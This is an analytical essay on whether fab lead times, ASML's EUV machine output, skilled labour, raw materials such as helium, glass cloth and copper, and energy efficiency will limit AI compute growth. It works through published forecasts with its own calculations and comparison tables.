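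Epoch AI forecasts that growth in AI spending will slow because larger expansions of compute take longer. A company that wants a few tens of thousands of GPUs can buy them within about half a year. One that wants hundreds of thousands may need a new data centre, which usually takes one to two years, and an investment of $300 billion may require new fabs. On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI argues that investors won't risk a thousandfold increase at once, so they will invest in steps of perhaps ten times and check the returns after each, and growth will slow as the steps take longer.

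Epoch AI starts from OpenAI's roughly $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI moves the date to about 2035. The five-year delay looks too long for the inputs. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold steps, so an extra year per step would delay the cluster by about two years. Epoch AI gets five by letting the delays accumulate. It also says the true effect may be only four months per step, which would delay the cluster by about seven months.

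The forecast assumes that investors will wait for results, but so far they mostly haven't. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year, faster than the starting rate in Epoch AI's forecast, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI acknowledges that a government could pay to shorten lead times, that companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and that robots might speed up construction, but it still expects a slowdown. The evidence since then points against a slowdown for data centres. However, a data centre is a much simpler building than a fab, and AI companies have not yet had to wait for fabs built entirely for them.

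### TSMC's building programme

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Leading-edge processes account for 70 to 80% of the budget, and advanced packaging, testing, masks and related work account for another 10 to 20% (van Gerven, *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B*, 2026). In October, the company raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44% but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

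C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in October that nearly 25 construction projects were under way, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. TSMC plans 13 plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad over the next few years, counting both wafer fabs and packaging plants. The building for the second Arizona fab is complete, and workers are installing the machines. TSMC has brought the start of production there forward to the third quarter of 2027, so getting from installation to production will take about a year.

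TSMC has also added a 3 nm fab in Tainan to its plans, with production due in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the October call, much sooner than Epoch AI's four to five years would imply. Some work may have begun earlier, and the area already has TSMC fabs, suppliers and trained staff. Still, the plan suggests that an experienced company can add a fab at an existing site much faster than it can start in a new country. Building abroad also costs more. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the overseas fabs lowered its gross margin, although it still reached 67.7%.

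With margins like that, lack of money does not explain why TSMC isn't building more. Its forecast for the fourth quarter implies an operating profit of about $31 billion, half of its capital budget for the whole year. This supports the view that cautious spending, rather than a hard limit, has held back chip production. Chipmakers remember earlier booms that left them with idle fabs, and for years they built less than AI companies now wish they had. They are becoming less cautious. 张 lists analysts' forecasts of $75 billion to $90 billion for TSMC's capital spending in 2027.

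Yet more money would not have bought many more wafers in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* reports that TSMC's annual estimate of how many machines it will need had risen to 1.5 times its late-2025 level by the end of the first quarter of 2026, and to 1.9 times by July. The capital budget rose by only about 15%, probably in part because machines ordered in the summer arrive, and appear in the accounts, a year or more later. Caution explains much of the shortage in 2026, but by 2027 the limit will be how many machines the suppliers can deliver.

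### What ASML can deliver

In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. The count excludes the newer high-NA machines, which print finer detail and which few fabs use so far. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* estimates that this would mean 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, and adds that customers had begun making down payments. Those payments reduce the risk of building ahead of demand, which is what makes long lead times costly.

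Sterling and Vifflin reported for Reuters that the plan might calm worries about a shortage (*ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, 2026). But three months later, in October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers" (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and even 2030.

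Fouquet is looking for extra capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond". It is probably too late to raise output much in 2027, since many of the parts for that year's machines must already be on order. In the spring, ASML had planned at least 60 machines for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027 (MarketBeat, *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The surge in demand that nearly doubled TSMC's equipment needs therefore added about five machines a year to ASML's near-term plans.

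ASML can grow faster than 30% when it has had time to prepare. Its 65 machines in 2026 are over 50% more than in 2025, Fouquet says in Earnings Whispers' *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). ASML can add another 30% in each of the next two years without new cleanrooms, according to Hsiao's *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (2026). At that rate, shipments would grow by about 37% a year from 2025 to 2028. Later increases may need more floor space, and ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026.

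The machines also get faster. ASML's current model can process 230 wafers an hour, and a version due in 2027 will manage 260, though ASML will ship only a few at first. A more powerful light source should raise the rate to about 330 by 2031. Speed would then improve by 7 to 8% a year, so if the number of machines grows 30% a year, the capacity of new machines grows about 40% a year.

Fabs can also speed up the machines they already own. ASML describes many of these upgrades as software that takes little machine time to install. The upgrades avoid nearly every delay in the table above, so customers short of capacity are buying many of them. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades will grow by about 50% in 2026.

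None of this has made the machines cheaper. ASML and its main customers have agreed on higher prices that will take full effect from 2028. Like the memory makers, ASML can keep any savings for itself while demand exceeds supply.

### How many chips a year of EUV machines can make

A simple calculation converts machines into chips. A wafer passes through an EUV machine once for each layer that needs the finest printing. Suppose a leading-edge processor wafer needs 20 such exposures, a machine handles 160 wafers an hour in real production, and it works 84% of the time. Then

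*160 × 8,760 hours × 0.84 ÷ 20 ≈ 59,000 wafers per machine per year*

The 20 exposures and the 84% are rough assumptions, and the result is sensitive to both. Using the rated speed of 230 wafers per hour instead of 160 would give about 85,000 wafers, but finer patterns often need more light, which slows the machine. At 160 wafers per hour, raising the number of exposures per wafer from 20 to 25 lowers the result to 47,000.

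ASML's 65 machines could therefore process about 3.8 million wafers a year if all of them made processors. But memory makers will buy many of them. ASML expects its revenue to rise by 75% from memory makers and 25% from advanced processor fabs in 2026. If memory makers accounted for a third of the combined revenue in 2025, their share would be about 41% in 2026. We therefore assume that 40% of the EUV machines go to memory and 60% to processors.

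| Step | Machines shipped in 2026 | Machines planned for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 65 | 110 |
| Left after memory makers take 40% | 39 | 66 |
| Processor wafers a year | 2.3 million | 3.9 million |
| Working dies, at 42 per wafer | 96 million | 163 million |
| GPUs with two dies each | 48 million | 82 million |

The 42 working dies come from the earlier example of 60 dies per wafer and a 70% yield. The die output in the 2026 column is about twelve times the rate at which NVIDIA was selling processor dies in the third quarter of 2025. If every wafer from one year's new machines went to AI, high-bandwidth memory and packaging would run short long before EUV capacity did.

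But this calculation overstates how many wafers each machine processes. Epoch AI's figures imply that fabs made 3.8 million wafers at 5 nm and below in 2025. At 59,000 wafers a year each, about 65 machines could have processed them all. ASML shipped around 40 EUV machines that year and had already been selling them for years, so the real fleet was much larger. Older machines are slower, some machines are used for memory or research, and no fab keeps all its machines busy all the time. Each machine may really add only half of 59,000 wafers a year, or less.

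ASML's plans add up to about 260 machines from 2026 through 2028. If 60% of them go to making processors, they could add 9.2 million wafers a year on the generous estimate of output per machine, raising total output to 3.4 times its 2025 level. That is growth of about 50% a year over three years, or about 30% a year if each machine produces half as much. Both rates are well below the 150% a year at which AI compute has been growing, so sustaining that pace will require a larger share of wafers for AI and better chips.

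The calculation also shows why spending more elsewhere can't make up for missing EUV machines. A fab that finishes 30,000 wafers a month would need six, or twelve on the cautious estimate. At $300 million each, they would cost $1.8 to $3.6 billion, a modest part of the $10–25 billion cost of a fab. A chipmaker would pay double for twelve more if it could find them, but only ASML makes them. Fabs could use older machines for some layers, but only with the costly repeated exposures they used before EUV.

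### Skilled people as a limit

Negele and colleagues regard people as the main limit. Their ceiling of 10^36 FLOP for the world's cumulative compute by 2034 is very high. An H100 performs about two petaFLOP/s at eight bits, or roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP in a year of running continuously. If the ceiling counts all the operations that chips perform, reaching it would take about 16 trillion H100s running for a year.

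ASML's planned machines would fall far short of that ceiling. On the generous estimate, the 260 machines could support about 480 million H100-equivalents a year. If fabs used them this way from 2029 to the end of 2034 and every chip ran without a break once made, the chips would have performed about 5 × 10^32 FLOP by the end, nearly 2,000 times less than the ceiling. Even if the chips were ten times better, the total would be almost 200 times too low. The finding therefore rules out only forecasts in which transformative AI needs extraordinary amounts of compute very soon. It is not evidence against several more years of growth at the current pace.

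The Samsung engineer disagrees that workers are the real constraint. There is a shortage, and the essay cites a McKinsey estimate that the industry will lack 90,000 skilled technicians. But entry-level courses take 8 to 10 weeks and a full technician's degree takes two years, which is less time than it takes to build the fab, so money can fix the shortage fairly quickly.

Both views can be right, because they probably concern different kinds of workers. A school can train someone to maintain pumps in a few months, but it can't produce an engineer with ten years' experience of raising yields or someone who knows how to polish the mirrors in an EUV machine. If each such expert can train one newcomer every two years, the number of experts could double in that time, which is growth of 41% a year. That would be roughly enough for ASML's plans but far too slow for compute to grow 2.5-fold a year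 through extra machines alone.

Advanced AI would weaken this limit more than any of the others. Much of an expert's work is analysis and judgement, which AI could do itself or teach to far more people at once.

### Would general AI build fabs faster?

In the essay, the engineer estimates that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, leading-edge capacity (7 nm and below) would grow by about 17 or 18% a year, even with humanoid robots, up from the 14% projected by the industry association SEMI. The engineer calls the increase "ultimately a guess", but it is based on more than three years of work on AI in fabs.

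The baseline looks too low for the current boom, as a comparison of growth rates shows.

| Growth in | Rate per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge capacity, SEMI's projection | 14% | 18 years |
| The same with general AI, the engineer's estimate | 17–18% | 14 to 15 years |
| EUV machines, ASML's plan for 2027 and 2028 | 30% | 9 years |
| Wafers at 5 nm and below, 2025 | about 50% | 6 years |

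The rates measure slightly different things. Some of the extra wafers in 2025 may have come from busier fabs and converted production lines rather than new capacity, so 50% is hard to sustain. ASML's plan is better evidence because it concerns the machines that every new leading-edge fab needs. Ordinary demand has already raised their growth well above the rate the engineer expected with general AI. The figure of 17 to 18% is therefore a poor guide to how fast capacity can expand, though AI could still add only a fifth or a third to whatever the growth rate is.

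The essay also gives ASML's output inconsistently, as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in two places and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is correct. At 65 a quarter, ASML would already be making 260 a year, and its output would be a much weaker reason to expect slow growth.

The engineer is right that a wafer takes months to finish, no matter how clever the AI is. This delays chips but doesn't limit how many a fab can make, because the fab starts new wafers every day, just as a car factory starts new cars before the first one leaves the line.

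Long processing times cause more delay during tuning, because each trial depends on the last. Engineers can't yet replace the trials with simulations, because a change at step 50 can cause defects at step 350, and some problems appear only when the fab runs a thousand wafers a day. But AI could still save a lot of time. Suppose tuning takes two years, split into six rounds of three months' processing and one month's analysis. Instant analysis would save six months. If AI also learned enough from each wafer to need only three rounds, tuning would take nine months. Fabs could also try more variants in each round, though this would waste some wafers. Physical trials set a minimum time for tuning, but the current one to two years is probably well above it.

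The supply of specialised machines is the hardest of the three to get around. ASML depends on suppliers who grind mirrors and build lasers, and each of them has to expand before ASML can. General AI could redesign parts so that more companies can make them, find faults sooner and plan the work better, but it would still need machines or robots to do the grinding. Customers have already ordered most of the EUV machines that will arrive in the two or three years the engineer's estimate covers, so the estimate may be about right for that period, though perhaps not for later ones.

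The engineer's case against humanoid robots is also stronger for running fabs than for building them. Automated systems already carry the wafers around a modern fab, and people mostly repair the machines. Replacing those people with robots would gain little, and a robot that fitted the wrong seal could ruin a very expensive machine. But construction sites and the workshops of ASML's suppliers use far more human labour, and they determine how fast fabs can expand.

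According to the essay, the engineer would change their mind if AI helped ASML go from making 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML plans to reach 110 a year in the same time without such AI, which is a third of the required increase.

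## Do raw materials limit chip production?

Cannell contrasted smaller transistors with growth that uses ever more of the Earth's resources. Chips themselves use very little raw material. Data centres use far more, mainly copper, and would strain world production long before chips did. But the shortages that worried chipmakers most in 2026 were of helium and glass cloth, which cost little compared with the chips that depend on them.

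### What goes into a wafer

TSMC had the capacity to process more than 16 million 300 mm wafers in 2024, according to the Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Hsinchu Fab5 Fab12A Certification Report* (2025). Each wafer weighs about 128 grams, so that many wafers would contain only about 2,000 tonnes of silicon.

Processing a wafer takes far more material than the wafer contains, and it also takes a lot of electricity. TSMC used about 35 kWh per mask layer (one round of printing and etching on one wafer) in 2025, a third more than in 2021, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*. At that average, a leading-edge wafer with 80 to 100 layers would need around 3,000 kWh. The actual figure is probably higher because EUV machines use a lot of power.

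The table's figures for water, gases and chemicals are scaled up by area from *The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip* (Williams, Ayres and Heller, 2002), a life-cycle study of a memory chip. Chips had fewer layers then, but fabs also recycled less water, so these figures are accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

| Input | Rough amount per leading-edge wafer |
|---|---|
| Silicon | 128 g, plus about as much lost in growing and sawing the crystal |
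| Electricity | 2,800 to 3,500 kWh |
| Water, much of it ultrapure | 14,000 litres |
| Gases, mostly nitrogen | 300 kg |
| Acids, solvents and other chemicals | 30 kg |

Nitrogen comes from the air, and common chemicals such as ammonia and isopropyl alcohol are bulk industrial products. Fabs buy these chemicals in a much purer form, and usually only the high-purity forms are scarce.

### Multiplying a year's chips by 100 and by 10,000

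We assume production of 10 million AI chips a year, close to the rate at which designers were selling them in late 2025. Sales have grown since, but even a 50% increase would change the results by less than a factor of 1.6.

The two processor dies in a chip take up about a twentieth of a wafer. The memory takes up several times more, so half a wafer per chip is a generous estimate for everything in the package. At that rate, 10 million chips need 5 million wafers, or about 1,300 tonnes of purified silicon including losses.

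*From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) gives the best figure for copper. The researchers took apart an NVIDIA A100, ground up the pieces and measured what was in them. They found 1,374 grams of copper, about 1,300 of it in the heatsink. The module contained only 13.4 grams of silicon, and most of that was in the circuit board, probably as glass fibre, rather than in the chip.

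The A100 analysis leaves out networking, storage and cooling, which matter more. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which assesses the training of a speech model called Moshi, found that server parts other than processors and GPUs required by far the most material resources. The building also needs cables, busbars (thick metal bars that carry current) and transformers. Data on the materials in AI data centres are limited (*Expert Assessment*, 2025), so the calculation below uses 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, which is close to a common estimate for conventional data centres. If each chip and its share of the equipment draw 1.5 kilowatts, 10 million chips need 15 gigawatts of capacity and 450,000 tonnes of copper. That is 45 kilograms per chip, over thirty times as much as in the A100 module.

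| Material | 10 million chips a year | × 100 | × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purified silicon | 1,300 t, or 0.01% of world silicon output | 1.4% | 1.4 times |
| Copper in the chip modules | 14,000 t, or 0.06% of world mine output | 6% | 6 times |
| Copper in whole data centres | 450,000 t, or 2% of world mine output | 2 times | 200 times |
| Water for the fabs | 70 million m³, or 0.002% of world freshwater use | 0.2% | 17% |

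The percentages are based on annual world output of about 9 million tonnes of silicon and 23 million tonnes of mined copper. Silicon makes up over a quarter of the Earth's crust, so the amount in the ground does not limit production. Copper reserves, the deposits that companies could mine profitably now, are about 980 million tonnes. At a hundred times today's volume, data centres would use that much in 22 years. At ten thousand times, they would need more than four times the reserves every year.

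Even silicon could run short temporarily. The whole chip industry uses the equivalent of roughly 110 million wafers a year, while a hundredfold increase in AI chips would need 500 million. Meeting that demand would require new plants to purify the silicon and grow the crystals. Solar panel makers already use around 2 million tonnes a year of silicon that is only somewhat less pure, which shows that building this capacity is possible.

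### Losing 30% of the world's helium

Fabs use helium to cool wafers during processing. Chips account for perhaps a fifth of world helium demand, and nearly all the supply is a by-product of natural gas. Qatar produced about 30% of the supply until the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Iranian strikes also damaged Qatar's infrastructure, and Russia restricted its helium exports in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

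Taiwan was vulnerable to the helium shortage because it bought nearly 88% of its rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). On July 10, China worsened the shortage by temporarily banning helium exports. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last.

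Yet the fabs seem to have kept running. By mid-July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The change of supplier took only months, though America's larger share may partly reflect lower total imports. In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company shutting a plant. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix had said earlier in the year that its stocks and range of suppliers left "almost no chance" of disruption, although it had an incentive to reassure its customers.

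Chipmakers can withstand helium shortages because they can outbid almost all other buyers. Suppose a $20,000 wafer needs $20 worth of helium. A tenfold rise in the helium price would add less than 1% to the wafer's cost, but it would make a party shop stop selling balloons. Outbidding works as long as other buyers still have some helium to give up. Substitution has played little part. Neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium for the same job, according to a physicist quoted by Marketplace.

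### Glass cloth and the looms that weave it

Chipmakers have been less successful with glass cloth. An AI chip sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server. Thin glass cloth stiffens the board, and the best grades barely expand when heated, which keeps a large package from warping. Rising demand and larger packages have made substrates scarce (Uko, 2026, *The ABF substrate data center roadmap*).

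The Japanese company Nittobo is the main supplier of low-expansion glass cloth. Orders exceed capacity at both Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, and Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. The price of glass cloth rose faster than that of any other circuit-board material in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *市佔率超過9成 豐田織布機華麗轉身成AI擴產瓶頸？* (2026). The article also suggests that looms could hold up expansion, because Toyota has over 90% of the market for them.

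Nittobo plans to expand its T-Glass capacity to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). That is about 38% growth a year, almost the same rate as ASML's planned growth in EUV machines. The latest addition to the plan costs about $127 million, less than half the price of one EUV machine, so a lack of money can't explain why the expansion takes until 2029.

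The delay comes from know-how and testing. A new producer needs the right glass recipe and must draw the melted glass into very fine threads and weave them into extremely thin cloth. Even then, new capacity adds little to supply until yields improve and customers approve the product (DIGITIMES, *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局*, 2026). Several Taiwanese companies are going through this now.

Glass cloth is a clear case of a flow limit without a stock limit, because factories cannot make enough of it even though glass is made mostly from sand. The shortage has also outlasted a war that cut off a third of the supply of helium, which has no substitute. The difference is probably that makers of advanced chips can take helium from hospitals, laboratories and balloon sellers, but they already buy most of the best glass cloth. High-bandwidth memory is scarce for the same reason.

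### Quartz, neon, gallium, germanium and photoresist

| Input and its use | Main supplier | Share used by chips | Disruption | How buyers coped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz, for the crucibles that hold molten silicon | Spruce Pine, North Carolina, with most of the world's supply | A minority; solar panels use more | Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024 | Stocks lasted until mining restarted within weeks |
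| Neon, for the lasers in older lithography machines | Ukraine, with about half the chip-grade supply before 2022 | Most of the purified gas | Ukraine's two main plants stopped in March 2022 | Stocks, recycling and producers in China and South Korea filled the gap within about a year |
| Gallium and germanium, for power, radio and optical parts | China, with nearly all new gallium and over half the germanium | Large for gallium, small for germanium | China banned exports to the US in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025 | Stocks and indirect imports; new refineries take years |
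| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on wafers | Japan, with about 90% of the EUV type | Nearly all of the EUV type | Japan restricted exports to South Korea in July 2019 | Japan approved the first shipments after about a month |

None of these disruptions stopped leading-edge production for long. Gallium matters least for AI processors, although it gets the most political attention. Falk and colleagues list 32 elements for the A100, and neither gallium nor germanium is among them, even though their procedure was designed to detect gallium. Gallium could become more important if data centres adopt gallium-based power supplies.

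A shortage of a small amount of a cheap material can stop a fab because the process needs every one of its inputs. Engineers tune hundreds of steps around a particular chemical from a particular plant, and a replacement of nominally the same purity can ruin the yield. In 2019, a faulty batch of photoresist damaged so many wafers at TSMC that the company lost about $550 million in quarterly sales. Qualifying a new supplier takes months, so a material's price is a poor measure of the damage its loss would do.

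This is a supply-chain problem, and the remedies are stockpiles, recycling and a second supplier. They cost little compared with a fab, but someone has to arrange them. The US government sold its federal helium system in 2024, then put helium on its list of critical materials in October 2026. An energy official warned St. John and a colleague that helium "could be a single point of failure". If a material were being depleted, costs would instead keep rising as miners turned to poorer deposits, and a new plant would give no lasting relief.

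### Pollution, ore and water at much larger scale

The better argument for a material limit is that the damage from extraction and manufacturing could become too great long before any material runs out. According to *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026), producing a graphics card now causes about 200 kg of carbon emissions, up from 50 kg in 2013. The paper estimates that producing the AI cards NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024 caused 698,000 tonnes of emissions. If the emissions the planet can tolerate were shared equally among everyone, that would be the annual share of about 708,000 people, roughly the population of Copenhagen.

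This burden is small at today's scale. At 100 times that scale, it would equal the budget of 71 million people, and at 10,000 times, that of 7 billion, or most of humanity. For metals, the figure at 10,000 times is 5.9 billion people. So if nothing about manufacturing changed, a 10,000-fold increase in chip production would be intolerable on environmental grounds alone.

Manufacturing will change, though. TSMC says the carbon footprint of its advanced wafers fell by 46.5% between 2023 and 2025, and 84% of the emissions from its own manufacturing come from energy use. Cleaner electricity could remove most of those. The trend in metals is also less certain than it looks. Morand and colleagues find that metal depletion per card has stayed flat, but this is largely because their model uses the same figure for every card's casing, heatsink and circuit board, which account for nearly all the depletion.

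*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) projects that metal depletion from AI video generation will rise about 45-fold by 2030 in its main scenario, but from a small base. The number of GPUs grows from about 73,000 to a little over 3 million, which is roughly how many designers sold in a single quarter of 2025. The paper also finds that the lifespan of a GPU affects metal depletion much more than the number of videos does.

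Mining metal for AI hardware does more damage than the metal's weight suggests. Falk and colleagues calculate that training GPT-4 used up hardware containing 7 tonnes of toxic materials. Nearly all of this is copper, and the world's mines produce 7 tonnes of copper in about ten seconds. However, copper ore often contains well under 1% copper, so producing 7 tonnes requires over 1,000 tonnes of rock, and the waste can leak acid and heavy metals into rivers for decades. In parts of Africa, metal concentrations in water near mines already far exceed drinking-water limits.

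Making ten thousand times as many chips as today and running them in copper-heavy data centres would require about 750 billion tonnes of ore a year, several times the total material people now extract for all purposes. As miners turned to lower-grade ore, the *r* of the chip production loop could fall below 1.

Water becomes a limit locally before it does globally. Even a hundredfold increase in chip production would hardly change world freshwater use, but fabs and data centres draw on particular rivers and aquifers. Coignion and colleagues note that nearly two thirds of the US data centres built since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. In February 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre in Santiago because the assessment had ignored the effect of climate change on the aquifer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and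 Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that Google withdrew the design and said a new one would use air cooling. The limit on water delayed the project and changed its cooling technology to one that generally uses more electricity.

### How many orders of magnitude

Copper is the common material most likely to reach a limit on its total stock. Cables and transformers can serve several generations of chips, and old copper can be melted down and reused, so the stock limits how much data-centre capacity can exist at once rather than how many chips factories can make over time. At 30 tonnes per megawatt, today's reserves would be enough for about 33 terawatts of data centres. All the copper that geologists have found or expect to find in minable deposits, about 5.6 billion tonnes, would be enough for nearly 190. The world now generates an average of about 3.5 terawatts of electricity,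 so even if power stations and other users took half the copper, the power supply would have to grow far larger before copper ran out.

These capacities are about 2,000 and 12,000 times the 15 gigawatts that a year's chips need in the example. With present designs, the stock of copper therefore allows chip production to grow by three to four orders of magnitude. Aluminium could add perhaps one more order of magnitude, since it is far more abundant and carries the same current at half the weight, but smelters would have to expand many times over.

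Helium could limit chip production at a similar point. AI's share of the world's wafers suggests it uses about 1% of the helium supply, so a hundredfold increase in AI chip production would require all the helium now produced. A ten-thousandfold increase would exhaust known helium resources in roughly two years, or in twenty if fabs recycled 90% of the helium they used.

Known deposits don't support Habryka's 10 to 20 orders of magnitude of growth, unless miners can work ordinary rock or chips need far less material for the same computation. But materials would run short much later than Cannell's argument requires. Growth of three orders of magnitude in AI's wafer supply would take 17 years at 50% a year, the 2025 rate, and seven and a half years even at the current growth rate of total AI compute.

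## Does energy limit compute when efficiency stops improving?

The electricity that AI needs is the product of two numbers:

*power = operations per second × energy per operation*

NVIDIA's H100 uses about 700 watts to perform a thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 1.4 trillion operations per joule. Smaller transistors used to lower both the energy and the cost per operation. If the energy per operation stops falling, ten times the compute takes ten times the electricity. The Earth receives enough sunlight for much more computing, but nobody can build power stations and grid connections fast enough to keep up with AI's current growth for long.

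### How fast efficiency is improving

Epoch AI gives two inconsistent rates of efficiency improvement for leading AI chips, roughly 40% a year and a doubling about every 2.7 years. Doubling every 2.7 years is a gain of only about 29% a year.

The faster rate comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which tracks leading processors at 16-bit precision. The slower rate matches a study of fifteen years of GPUs at 32-bit precision, cited in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Both rates may be right for the chips they describe, but the slower one fits the other evidence better. NVIDIA's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from four years earlier, a gain of 32% a year. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of AI scaling used 28% a year for GPUs since 2010. We use 30%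 a year in the calculations below.

The compute sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, the power needed to run each year's new chips grows 1.9-fold a year. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) similarly estimates that data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled every year. Without efficiency gains, the power needed for each year's new chips would grow 2.5-fold a year, reaching 98 times today's level after five years instead of 26 times.

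Epoch AI also finds that the power drawn per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, because efficiency and price-performance improved at similar rates. Since 2023, price-performance has improved faster than efficiency. An H100 drew 700 watts and cost $30,000, or 23 watts per thousand dollars. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts and costs $37,000, or 27 watts per thousand dollars. The same budget therefore buys chips that draw about 16% more power.

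Cannell thought electricity could soon make up most of the cost of running a GPU. It hasn't yet, mainly because GPUs are so expensive. A 1,000-watt chip needs about 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1,500 a year, so four years of electricity cost about a sixth as much as the chip.

### AI's power use today

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and losses. The estimate is a maximum because it assumes every chip is installed and fully used. Thirty GW is 0.9% of the world's average electricity generation of 3.5 terawatts.

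The world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Thirty gigawatts of AI chips running at full power all year would account for more than half of that, but the real share must be smaller because many of those chips arrived late in the year and few sites run at full capacity.

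The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of its computing equipment at 1,037 MW, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. xAI's Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate it would reach about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028, but the largest site now planned for that date, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, will have 2.3 GW. Unless companies enlarge their plans, the largest site's capacity will grow more slowly.

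### Making a chip takes much less energy than running it

AI chips take far more energy to run than to make, although Cannell treats new fabs as the main consumers of resources. At the earlier estimates of 3,000 kilowatt-hours per wafer and half a wafer per AI chip, a chip takes about 1,500 kilowatt-hours to make. Running it at full load, including cooling and other equipment, uses that much in 25 days. Over four years at 60% load, running the chip takes about 35 times as much energy as making it. This leaves out the energy for mining, servers and buildings, but running the chip would still take more energy even if making it took several times the estimate.

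The first phase of TSMC's Arizona plant will draw 200 megawatts, according to Works in Progress. If a similar fab made 20,000 wafers of AI processors a month, with 21 two-die GPUs per wafer, it would produce five million GPUs a year. Running them would take 12.6 GW, over 60 times what the fab draws, and the next year's output would need another 12.6 GW. Electricity therefore hardly limits how many fabs can be built, but it could easily limit how many of their chips can run.

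### How much efficiency is left

Ho and colleagues estimate the limit for CMOS, the type of circuit in practically all processors. They count two main uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

*energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)*

A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a typical operation. A practical chip also needs control circuits, so the upper estimate is 3,000. Using similar ranges for every term gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule for the limit. Ho and colleagues then assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16 bits. That is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a plausible range of 50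 to 1,000 times.

The wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance per centimetre (the charge they take up per volt) has hardly changed in one or two decades. Fetching a single bit from DRAM takes about 5,000 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule), while a 16-bit operation takes about 150. An H100 uses around 700 femtojoules per operation in all, so arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of the energy it uses. Designers can therefore save a lot of energy by keeping data close to where the chip uses it, even if transistors stop shrinking.

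Cannell's estimates allow less improvement. Cannell put the energy per switch at about 5 × 10^−18 joules in current GPUs and the minimum for a fast transistor at about 2 × 10^−18, only 2.5 times lower. That minimum is twice the highest value that Ho and colleagues allow for an ideal switch. Transistor density could still rise about 50-fold. If a chip used both improvements fully and its transistors were as active as today's, it would give off 20 times as much heat per square centimetre, which Cannell foresaw as the obstacle to denser chips.

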